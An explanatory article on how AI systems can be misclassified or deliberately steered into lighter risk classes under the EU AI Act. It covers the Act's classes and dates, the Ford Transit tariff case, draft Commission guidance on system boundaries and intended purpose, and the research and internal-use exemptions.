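# Misclassification and category arbitrage under class-based rules for AI systems

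## How class-based rules work and how a system ends up in the wrong class

A class-based rule imposes obligations that depend on the category a system, model or company falls into. Much of the law on artificial intelligence takes this form. From December 2027, a program that ranks job applicants in the European Union will be subject to many legal duties, while one that ranks holiday photographs will be subject to almost none, even if the two share most of their code. Rules for medical software and driver assistance also work by class, as do much older laws such as customs tariffs. Misclassification means placing a system in a class that the rule, correctly read, does not assign to it. This can happen by accident or because somebody profits from it.

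Legislators sort AI systems into classes because compliance costs money and most systems do little harm. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the EU's AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Most people would want that burden on software that decides who gets a loan, but not on a spam filter. So the Act, like most laws of its kind, reserves its strictest duties for the uses its drafters thought most dangerous.

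Sorting systems into classes distorts developers' incentives at the boundaries. The Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Both vary by degrees, but a system either has an obligation or it doesn't. Suppose two nearly identical tools fall on either side of a boundary, and the duties on the stricter side cost C. The developer of the tool on that side saves C by moving it across, so any change that costs less than C is worth making, whether or not it makes the tool safer.

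Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point to a possible "cliff effect" in the Act's ban on live biometric identification. Police may not use such systems in real time in public spaces, with three exceptions. If they run the identification later on recorded footage, the system is only high-risk. The delay puts the system in a different class, but it is much less clear that it changes what happens to the person on the footage.

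### The AI Act's classes and their dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, sorts AI systems into classes mainly by use. It has a separate set of classes for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Lawmakers added the model classes late, after the release of ChatGPT, and the two sets do not fit together neatly. The dates below include changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

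| Class | What puts a system or model there | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | One of nine listed practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ninth, on sexual images made without consent and child abuse material |
| High-risk, by use | A use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or exam grading | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, by product | The system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
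| Transparency duties | The system talks to people or generates synthetic content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
| General-purpose AI models | The model can do many different tasks | 2 August 2025 |
| Systemic-risk models | A general-purpose model with especially strong capabilities | 2 August 2025 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the count of nine prohibitions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the date for the model classes. A system that matches none of the rows has no class-specific duties, though the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

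One system can fall into several rows at once. Kaminski and Selbst liken the tiers for systems to a traffic light, but concede in a footnote that the comparison is limited for this reason. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because it is used in hiring, and it triggers the transparency duties because it converses with people. The company that supplied the underlying model has duties of its own. Some systems are high-risk both by use and by product, and for these the 2026 amendment requires the provider (the party that supplies the system under its own name) to follow the assessment procedure of the product law. Anyone classifying a system therefore has to run every test and not stop at the first match, which is an easy mistake to make.

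Both high-risk dates are postponements. The general date had been 2 August 2026, but many national authorities and the technical standards for providers were not ready in time. The European Parliament's timeline records two missed deadlines for the standards in 2025 and only one published standard by October 2026. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, no provider yet has to meet the main high-risk duties, and there is no enforcement record to show whether providers classify their systems correctly.

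### Who assigns the class, and who has the facts

Lawmakers can write the classes out as a list. The Act lists its prohibitions in the body of the law, so only the full legislative process can change them. Annex III is also a list, but the Commission can add a use to it by a quicker procedure if the use falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. A list specifies which kinds of use are covered, but not whether a particular product falls under one of them. Lawmakers could decide in 2024 that software for screening job applicants was worth regulating, but only the developer of a "talent insights dashboard" knows whether recruiters use it for screening.

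Under self-classification, the developer or user of a system decides its class first, and an authority may check later. The clearest case in the Act is the Article 6(3) filter, which lets a provider declare that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk. Kaminski and Selbst stress that nobody reviews the declaration beforehand. The provider must write down its assessment and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the assessment. The provider gains from the lighter class and holds nearly all the facts, while the authority has to guess from the register which systems deserve a closer look.

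A rebuttable presumption shifts that work to the developer. When the computation used to train a general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The provider must notify the Commission, and may then argue that this particular model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. Here too the developer has the facts, including the training figure, but once that figure is known, staying silent no longer helps, because the model remains in the strict class unless the developer produces evidence against it. The weak point is that the developer measures and reports the figure.

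The last way is designation, in which an authority itself decides to put a system, model or company into a class. The Commission can do this with a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Designation can cover a model whose effects look harmful even though its numbers look harmless. But the authority alone must learn that the model exists, judge what it can do, and defend that judgment if the provider objects.

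The developer starts out better informed in all four arrangements. The drafters choose who has to act when the facts are missing and what class the system has in the meantime.

### Mistakes, arbitrage, avoision and evasion

A system can end up in the wrong class, or in a suspiciously light one, for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. One example is a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a listed high-risk use.

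The provider of a recruitment tool may read the list of high-risk uses, conclude in good faith that the tool does not do "ranking" because a recruiter sees every application anyway, and treat it as unregulated. If that reading is wrong, the provider has made an honest mistake. Providers can also place a system in too high a class. A company that sells a spelling checker for job advertisements may register it as high-risk out of caution, and so pay for duties that protect nobody. In the preamble to its 2026 amendment, the European Union gave over-classification as a reason for narrowing the definition of a safety component, a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. According to the preamble, the old wording risked making the high-risk class broader than the danger justified.

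Suppose the provider understands the rule and wants its tool out of the class. It could remove the ranking function. The tool would then leave the class legitimately, because it would no longer do what the class exists to regulate. Or the provider could keep the ranking, rename it "suggested reading order", and add a step in which a recruiter clicks to confirm. If recruiters follow the order as before, applicants face the same risk under a lighter class. This is category arbitrage, which means arranging a system, its description or its ownership to get a lighter class without a matching fall in risk.

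Arbitrage and misclassification overlap but are different. Arbitrage concerns a system's risk, so a provider can engage in it while classifying the system correctly under the rule. This happens if the rule does exclude the renamed tool from the class. An inspector can then do little, because the fault is in the rule. If the rule still covers the tool, the provider has misclassified it.

Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, which places it between plainly lawful avoidance and plainly unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues count a behaviour as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent in some way, and is economically rational, meaning that it brings some benefit over simply complying. Evasion fails the first condition. For example, a provider is evading the law if it tells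 an authority that its tool does not rank applicants, knowing that the tool does.

The first test is harder to apply than it looks because the meaning of a new law's wording is partly unknown until a court interprets it. A provider may believe it is engaged in avoision and learn years later that it was in breach all along.

### Three places to look for avoision

Yew and colleagues sort the possible manoeuvres into three tiers, by how much of the Act the company escapes.

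A developer gains most by keeping a system outside the law's scope altogether. The developer might place a human reviewer between the AI and its effects and argue that the result is no longer a machine-based system with any autonomy, or wrap a model in conventional rule-based software and call the whole thing conventional. Seed producers set a precedent when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. They turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that were technically not "genetically modified".

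A company that cannot avoid the Act's scope may still exploit its exemptions for scientific research and open-source releases. It could label commercial work as research, or publish a model under an open licence while holding back what others would need to use it. Japan similarly used the research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

The third tier concerns what Yew and colleagues call consequential categories, the classes inside the law that decide how heavy the duties are. A company at this tier accepts that the Act applies and tries to get into a class with lighter duties. It might present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, train a model to stay just under the computing threshold, or define its product's purpose so narrowly that a customer who uses it for anything else becomes the responsible provider.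 Category arbitrage as defined above is broader than this tier, since a company can also use scope or an exemption to get a lighter class.

The paper cannot establish how often companies do this, because its catalogue is a set of hypotheses about what a rational company could do. Its title refers to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that in June 2025 there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act, and they rely on older episodes from other fields and often other countries. They add that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might rule out some of the manoeuvres. The taxonomy is useful as a list of places to check, but it is not evidence that companies are using these manoeuvres.

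### Vans with temporary seats

One of those older episodes has a full court record. Yew and colleagues describe a carmaker that imported vehicles as passenger cars to get a lower duty, then removed the seats so that they counted as light trucks. They attribute this to Chrysler, in connection with a 2001 model, but the litigation and settlement over seat-stripping concern Ford and its Transit Connect van. Chrysler may also have worked around the duty, since The Daily Signal's *TPP to Roast the Chicken Tax…Someday* (2015) lists it with Subaru and Mercedes among the companies that did.

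The duty dates from a trade dispute of the 1960s, when Europe taxed American chicken and the United States responded with a 25% tariff on trucks. The tariff on passenger vehicles is 2.5%. For a van declared at $20,000, the duty is $5,000 if it is classed as a truck and $500 if it is classed as a passenger vehicle. Fitting a rear seat to change the van's class therefore saves money if the seat costs less than $4,500 to build, ship and discard.

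Ford built the vans to order in Turkey and knew from the vehicle identification number which ones customers had ordered as cargo vans. It shipped those with a second row of seats anyway and declared them as passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, a subcontractor unbolted the seats, fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. The seats were recycled or discarded. Over time Ford made the seats cheaper by removing the head restraints, then four of the seven wires in the seatback, and by no longer painting the visible metal of the frame.

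According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013), import specialists at the port of Baltimore noticed the conversions while reviewing one of Ford's customs entries. The agency ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles, and Ford sued.

Two courts then reached opposite conclusions from the same undisputed facts. In the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017), the judge considered the vans as they stood at the border, seats included, and found legitimate tariff engineering, an importer's long-recognised right to design goods to attract the lowest duty. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) reversed that decision. The passenger class covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the appeal judges held that applying this phrase requires considering intended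 use. They granted that much of the van's structure, such as its car chassis and windowed side doors, pointed towards passengers, but weighed this against the stripped-down rear area, a Ford brochure advertising how easily the cargo area could be loaded, and a company record stating that the seats "will be scrapped". The judges called the seats "sham rear seats". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020.

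Ford's practice counted as lawful avoidance in 2017 and as misclassification in 2019, though the vans had not changed. The ruling kept the distinction Ford had relied on. The customs-law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) emphasised that companies may still design a product to meet the terms of a cheaper class. Ford lost because the feature that qualified its vans for the cheaper class was never meant to be used, and Ford removed it as soon as the inspection was over.

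No court decided whether Ford also crossed into unlawful evasion. In March 2024 the company agreed to pay $365 million to settle the claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*, describes a scheme to avoid duties but notes that the claims are only allegations and that liability was not determined. The sum also covers a separate allegation that Ford understated the value of some vans, so it is not the amount paid over the seats alone. UPI (2024) reported that more than 160,000 vehicles were involved. Ford began importing them in 2009, Customs opened its investigation in early 2012, and the settlement came more than ten years after the last vans arrived.

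## Deciding what the system is and what it is for

The appeal judges in the Ford case had to settle what Ford had designed a van to carry before they could say which tariff class it belonged to. A provider classifying software under the AI Act faces a similar question about purpose, but first has to decide whether the product is an AI system and which components belong to it. Mistakes at this stage carry through the rest of the classification, because every later test depends on how the system and its purpose were defined.

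The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what counts as an AI system, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover a system's boundary and purpose. Neither is binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

The 2026 guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's guide, *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for the final version. The Commission appears not to have adopted it by early December,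 so the rules on split systems and general-purpose assistants described below may still change.

### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

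Most of these elements exclude very little. Anything that computes is machine-based, and the European Commission includes quantum computers and biological systems that compute. A program has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly or controlled by hand, even if people enter every input and review every result. The word "may" makes adaptation optional. Objectives can be implicit in the training data, and a "virtual environment" can be any digital space or flow of data.

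Inference is therefore the element that matters most in practice. The Commission recognises two families of techniques that enable it: machine learning, in which a system learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis belong to the second family, so they count as AI even though nobody trained them on data. A provider who equates AI with machine learning can easily leave such a system out by honest mistake.

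The Act's preamble excludes software "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission's examples include database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission also excludes a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules, and machine learning that only speeds up an established calculation, such as the cloud physics in a weather model.

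These exclusions are hard to apply consistently. The Commission lists search methods among the AI techniques, yet excludes the chess program, which works by searching through possible moves. It counts diagnostic expert systems as AI, but refers a few pages later to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The owner of a rule-based triage program could find support for calling it AI or for calling it non-AI.

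Much more money depends on how the rules treat regression. Logistic regression fits weights to past cases and uses them to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". On a close reading, this covers tools that accelerate regression, but a lender may read it as covering regression itself. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, opposes any such exclusion because regression models can do serious harm in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions.

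The Commission treats many years of settled use as one sign that a system is excluded. That sign concerns a method's age, and lenders can use old methods to refuse loans too. If the exclusion did cover regression, a lender could replace a newer model with a regression, turn down largely the same applicants and argue that the Act no longer applied. The change might lower the risk somewhat, since a short list of weights is easier to inspect, but the test doesn't require any reduction in risk.

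The European Commission's draft chapter on Annex III classifies as high-risk an AI tool that matches voters with the closest party. A footnote adds that such a tool is not an AI system if it only applies fixed scores to a static questionnaire. The Commission thus openly accepts that two tools can both give voters a "closest match" and still be classified differently.

### Wrapping a model in conventional software

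The exclusion for human-written rules gives providers a reason to hide a model among such rules, a tactic that Yew and colleagues include in their catalogue. Suppose a recruitment program contains 200 hand-written rules, one of which moves an application to a second list if its match score is below 40, and a trained model produces that score. The provider may describe the program as rule-based, but the exclusion doesn't apply. The preamble limits it to systems whose rules were written "solely" by people, and nobody wrote the rules the model uses to score a CV.

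In a subtler version, the developer removes the model before release. It uses past hiring decisions to train a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It then copies the branches out as several hundred if-then statements and ships only those. The finished product does not learn, but the European Commission applies the definition to a system's whole life, including its development, and reads the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs as referring to the development phase. On this reading, the program is an AI system because its rules came from data.

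The developer's one remaining argument is that a tree with two or three branches might qualify for the Commission's exclusion of systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. But the Commission's examples are averages and similar baselines, so the argument weakens quickly as the tree grows.

Rules copied from a model tend to have oddly precise thresholds. A recruiter might decide to reject applicants with less than two years in their last job, but is unlikely to have chosen 2.37 years. An inspector can also ask who wrote each rule and why, and whether the rules change whenever the company has collected new data. A provider that wrote its rules by hand should be able to answer these questions easily.

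Providers can also make the opposite mistake and forget to ask whether they have an AI system. The European Commission may have done this when it included an "AI-enabled grade calculator", which computes a weighted average of a pupil's marks, among the education tools it would exempt from the high-risk class. If the tool does only that, it looks like the basic data processing that the 2025 guidelines exclude from the definition of an AI system. It would then need no exemption, and its provider would have nothing to document or register.

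### Where the system ends

Commercial software rarely consists of a single model. A recruitment suite might contain a parser that turns CVs into structured records, a matcher that scores each record against the vacancy, and a scheduler that books interviews. If the provider could classify each part separately, it could split a high-risk function into parts that each look low-risk. It could say that the parser only extracts data, the matcher only compares two texts, and another module only sorts a list.

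In paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission says it wants to stop providers from circumventing the high-risk class through system design. It therefore treats several AI systems as one when they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A module that would qualify for an exemption on its own loses it if the larger system influences key aspects of the decision.

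The rule also applies to linked AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. One agent might collect applicants' public profiles, another summarise them, and a third draft the list of people to invite. The provider has to classify the chain by what it does as a whole.

In one of the Commission's examples, a tool for judges who handle many similar cases extracts the facts of a claim, groups them with those of similar claims, finds earlier decisions with matching reasoning, and suggests text for the new decision. The Commission classifies the whole tool as high-risk. A product that only extracted and grouped the facts could be exempt as mere preparation.

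Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The scheduler in the recruitment suite probably meets both conditions, since without it the same people would get interviews and someone would book them by hand. The parser fails the second condition because the matcher works from its records, so an applicant whose foreign degree the parser drops will get a lower score. Yet the same parser, sold alone to organise CVs in a database that recruiters can search, would fit one of the Commission's examples of an exempt tool.

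BSA, a trade association for business software companies, objects to that last consequence. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) warns that the developer of a low-risk component could acquire high-risk duties because another company, outside its control, builds the component into a hiring tool. BSA points out that Article 25 already makes a company that changes a system's purpose in this way the system's new provider.

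The objection is weaker against paragraph 75 than against paragraph 90, which restates the rule for exemptions. Paragraph 75 classifies the combined system, so one could argue that only the company that combined the parts is its provider. Under paragraph 90, the component itself is high-risk once it forms part of such a system. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 78, under which a provider assesses the intended use before the system goes on the market, when it cannot know what others will build with it. The Commission could answer most of the objection by limiting paragraph 90 to combinations that the component's provider intended. The rule would still cover a provider that splits up its own product.

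BSA also complains that "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could stretch to a whole business process. Some cases are clear, but a tool that decides which 500 of 5,000 applications a recruiter opens first is harder to classify if the recruiter eventually opens them all.

If a company splits a product into modules only to change its class, there will probably be commercial evidence of it. The company may sell the modules on one price list, or may have divided a working product shortly before the rules took effect. Every buyer of one module may also buy the other, whereas a genuine component usually has some customers who use it for something else.

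### Intended purpose and the documents that fix it

Once the provider knows what the system consists of, it has to say what the system is for. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The evidence for it is what the provider says in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The intended purpose is different from the "objectives" in the definition of an AI system, which are internal to the software. For example, a company assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.

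The provider writes every document on that list. This is reasonable because the provider must classify the system before anyone has bought it, when there is no customer behaviour to look at. The European Commission therefore does not require a system to be in use before it counts as high-risk, but it does not treat capability alone as enough either. For example, a tool for comparing tender offers is not a recruitment system just because a buyer could use it to choose between self-employed people.

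The drawback is that a provider can influence its system's class through its choice of words. It can describe the purpose so narrowly that every sensitive use appears to be the customer's idea, or so vaguely that no listed use appears at all. Honest mistakes happen because different teams describe the same system. Lawyers write the terms of service, engineers write the technical documentation, and the sales team writes a web page. If only the web page mentions recruitment, the people who classify the system may never see it, even though the page counts towards the system's intended purpose.

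Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers documents that are vague or contradict each other. If the documents present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies above all to uses that the system can perform and that the provider could reasonably expect. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use it excludes. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. To check this, the Commission also looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not name.

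### The dispute over general-purpose assistants

Taken literally, paragraph 12 covers some of the most widely used software in the world. DLA Piper, which names Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT as examples of multi-purpose systems, reads the paragraph as presuming that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes. The firm notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration, and says the rule "may set a high bar". When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared broadly marketed tools would be treated as high-risk.

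In its July response to the consultation, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that the draft would in effect abolish the category of general-purpose AI systems. BSA wants the customer who chooses a high-risk use to be responsible for it, because providers often cannot see or control what customers do with such a system. In its September paper, BSA adds that a general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes, so the draft turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability.

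The Act's wording gives this argument some support. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, and the European Commission explains that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Foreseeability alone therefore cannot show that a provider intends a use. Under paragraph 12, the evidence of intention has to come from the broad marketing.

The Commission explains its approach only briefly. In paragraph 11 it observes that one system can serve many contexts, and asks providers to describe the intended use unambiguously. The reason for going further is presumably that, if silence counted as exclusion, the provider of the most widely usable product would have the least to declare. Like the Act's presumption for large models, paragraph 12 places the consequences of any doubt on the party that can most easily resolve it.

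BSA also overstates what the draft requires. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider presents the system and requires consistent limits in the documents. BSA reads it as letting a provider escape the high-risk class only by preventing every high-risk use, which no provider can do. BSA's proposal to delete the sentence about foreseeable uses would not achieve much either, because the presumption is in the sentence before it. The deletion would mainly remove the hint that the presumption applies chiefly to uses the system can perform.

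BSA's request for examples of sufficient limits is more useful. The European Commission offers one for elections: a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice, or that provides only neutral facts about the vote, is not high-risk. There the limit is part of the product's behaviour. None of the draft's recruitment examples is a general-purpose assistant, so a provider cannot tell whether its assistant must decline to rank CVs or whether it is enough to state in the documents that the assistant is not intended for ranking them.

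If documents are enough, paragraph 12 may be too easy to satisfy. A provider could paste the same exclusion into every document, delete its recruitment examples and keep selling to the same personnel departments. Applicants would still face the same rankings. The employer might become the provider by giving the system a new purpose, but it would know far less about the model than the company that built it. According to CADE, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe wants the Commission to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities in this way. Paragraph 12 would at least stop a provider from advertising a high-risk use while disclaiming the duties that come with it.

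### A general assistant with a CV-screening template

Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on a large language model. Its terms of service forbid use in employment decisions, but its template gallery includes a prompt called "Screen CVs", which compares uploaded CVs with a job description and returns the five best candidates.

The assistant is an AI system, since its model learned from data. The template is only text and infers nothing, but the company supplies it as part of the product so that the assistant will screen CVs. The gallery is at least promotional material and probably also part of the instructions for use. It contradicts the terms of service, but under paragraph 12 the disclaimer does not cancel out the promotion. The assistant is therefore high-risk, because Annex III covers software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission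 gives the example of a matching tool that shows recruiters lists, such as the top five candidates, which they are free to override.

The result depends on small changes in what the company supplies:

| What the company supplies | Likely class under the draft |
|---|---|
| The screening template, with a disclaimer in the terms of service | High-risk, because the template promotes the use that the disclaimer excludes |
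| No template and no stated limits, with marketing "for any task" | High-risk by the presumption in paragraph 12, which is the result BSA disputes |
| No template, and a specific exclusion of all high-risk uses in every document | Probably not high-risk, though an employer who screens CVs with it may become the provider |
| A template that only copies details from CVs into a searchable table, with all other high-risk uses excluded in every document | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task, if nothing scores or ranks the applicants |

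A company can fall into the first row by accident when somebody in marketing adds a popular template. An inspector can check for this by comparing the terms of service with the template gallery, sales presentations and customer stories. Records of how often customers run the template would also help, because a company can hardly deny intending a use that it measures and reports to its investors.

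The case is less clear if customers write the templates and share them through the company's gallery, because the company did not draft the screening prompt. But if the company sorts such prompts under a "Recruitment" heading and recommends the best ones, that looks much like the product positioning mentioned in paragraph 12.

### A school product presented as a general-purpose model

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor for secondary schools and tries the relabelling that Yew and colleagues describe. The tutor sets exercises, comments on essays and produces a report with a grade for each pupil at the end of every unit. The company calls it a general-purpose model that teachers may use as they see fit, and hopes that only the duties for models will apply.

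The tutor is an AI system, not just a model, whatever the company calls it. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes an AI system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface, and the tutor has pupil accounts, exercises and reports. If the company also supplies the underlying model, it may have to meet the duties for models as well, but these do not replace the duties for high-risk systems. Labelling the product as general makes the strict class more likely, because under paragraph 12 broad marketing without consistent limits brings high-risk uses into the intended purpose.

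The company then has to compare the tutor's functions with the education uses in Annex III, one of which is evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission limits this use to summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, and excludes formative assessment, which gives pupils feedback while they learn. The tutor's exercises and essay comments are formative, but its reports make it high-risk. The Commission describes almost the same product, a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports include grades that the teacher uses when setting end-of-term marks. It classifies that assistant as high-risk even though most of what it does is formative.

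The company could remove the grades and sell the tutor only for practice. If teachers then stop basing marks on the reports, the risk has fallen and the lighter class is justified. But if the reports replace a "B" with "secure", and a help page explains how to enter "secure" in the gradebook, the company has changed only the wording. An inspector should look for a gradebook export, a function for uploading marking schemes, or a customer story about hours saved on marking.

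The hardest case is when teachers use the reports for marks without any encouragement from the provider. In the Commission's example, the teacher's use of the reports makes the assistant high-risk, but Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified. The draft does not explain how to reconcile the two. A provider that knows about the practice and leaves its documents unchanged would struggle to argue that it never intended the use.

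According to CADE, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe believes that formative assessment by AI can significantly affect what pupils learn, and should be classed as high-risk on the same terms as summative assessment. A company would then gain nothing by renaming a grade as feedback. The change could also place the strictest duties on pronunciation trainers and reading aids used in schools, whose mistakes usually do pupils very little harm.

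## Claiming a research, internal-use or open-source exemption

The company behind the school tutor might still hope to avoid classifying it by describing it as a research project, using it only in schools that the company runs itself, or publishing it under an open licence. The AI Act has provisions on all three situations, and a company that fits one of them may escape duties that it would otherwise have under any class. Anyone can read an open licence, but to judge a claim of research or internal use, a reviewer needs facts that only the company has.

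### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are put on the market or into service. A company building a hiring tool for sale can therefore rely on Article 2(8) while it builds the tool, but never on Article 2(6).

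The exemption for testing can end before the product goes on sale. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The exemption covers the developer of the hiring tool when it replays old applications on its own computers, but not when it lends the tool to an employer for a month to sort live applications, even for free.

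Most disputes under Article 2(6) will be about the word "sole". The trade article *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes four cases. A system that researchers develop and use only in a laboratory is exempt, and a diagnostic system in routine patient care is not. A commercial tool remains subject to the Act even if its buyer uses it only for research, because it was not developed specifically for research. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a system built for practical use and later redirected entirely to research.

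EU law also has no single definition of scientific research. While the AI Act was still a proposal, Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued that this left room for regulatory arbitrage. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she thought the drafters had overlooked how often modern research combines several disciplines and involves both public and private bodies. For example, a software company could pay a university to run its triage model as a study, then use the results to improve the version it sells. The university's purpose may be purely scientific while the company's is not, and Article 2(6) doesn't specify whose purpose counts.

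A research label may still protect a company less than it hopes. Yew and colleagues mention that American courts created an experimental-use defence to patent infringement, but that several defendants lost when they used it for activities that raised their revenue.

Academics probably often make honest mistakes about whether the research exemption covers them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the Act's duties could apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise. A research team that posts a working model online has supplied it to the public, and supplying it free of charge can still count as commercial activity. This risk is greater for a corporate laboratory than for a university department.

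A reviewer should ask for dated copies of the research protocol, the funding contract and the agreement on who owns the results. The most useful record is a list of everyone who receives the system's output. If a score reaches a doctor who is treating a patient, or a dataset reaches a product team, research is no longer the sole purpose. For Article 2(8), the reviewer needs to know when someone outside the development team first used the system, and on whose data.

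### Using a system or model only in-house

The Act usually applies to a company's AI systems even if the company sells nothing. It applies when a provider places a system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. It also applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds credit-scoring software for its own loan officers is therefore the provider of a high-risk system. In-house teams can easily miss this if they take "provider" to mean "vendor".

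It is harder to tell whether an exemption covers a general-purpose model, because the Act only mentions placing such models on the market and has no equivalent of putting them into service. Its definition of these models also leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, in the preamble, adds that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected.

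Pistillo (2025), of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that these passages mostly do not let a developer keep its strongest models outside the Act. Developers usually connect a model to tools and give it permissions, which turns it into an AI system. When they put that system into service for their own staff, the model inside it counts as being on the market under Recital 97. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the phrase "placing on the market" to cover internal use directly, though the Commission's guidelines include use for internal processes among their examples of market placement.

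The argument has gaps. The recital's exception for purely internal processes still applies, and a recital can guide the reading of an article but can't replace it. The phrase "own use in the Union" also may not cover a model that only staff in California use. Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as research results that the company shares with its European office.

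The outcome matters because a developer's in-house models are often its most capable. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Developers also use such models to help design and train the next ones. If in-house use were exempt, a company might have to assess the systemic risks of the model it sells but not those of a stronger one that its engineers use every day. This would be category arbitrage if the company held the stronger model back to avoid the assessment. A developer might also claim the research exemption in Article 2(6) by arguing that the model is used only for research. Pistillo would accept that only for a model specifically developed and deployed for scientific research, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. Legislators can avoid most of this argument by mentioning internal use in the law, as California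 did in 2025 when it required large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer another way to bring some in-house models under the Act. The Commission treats as one model everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the initial training that gives a model its general abilities). If a company sells one version and keeps a stronger one from the same run for internal use, the duties for the first should extend to the second. The guidelines are not binding, and a company can avoid this result by starting a new run, though doing so is expensive.

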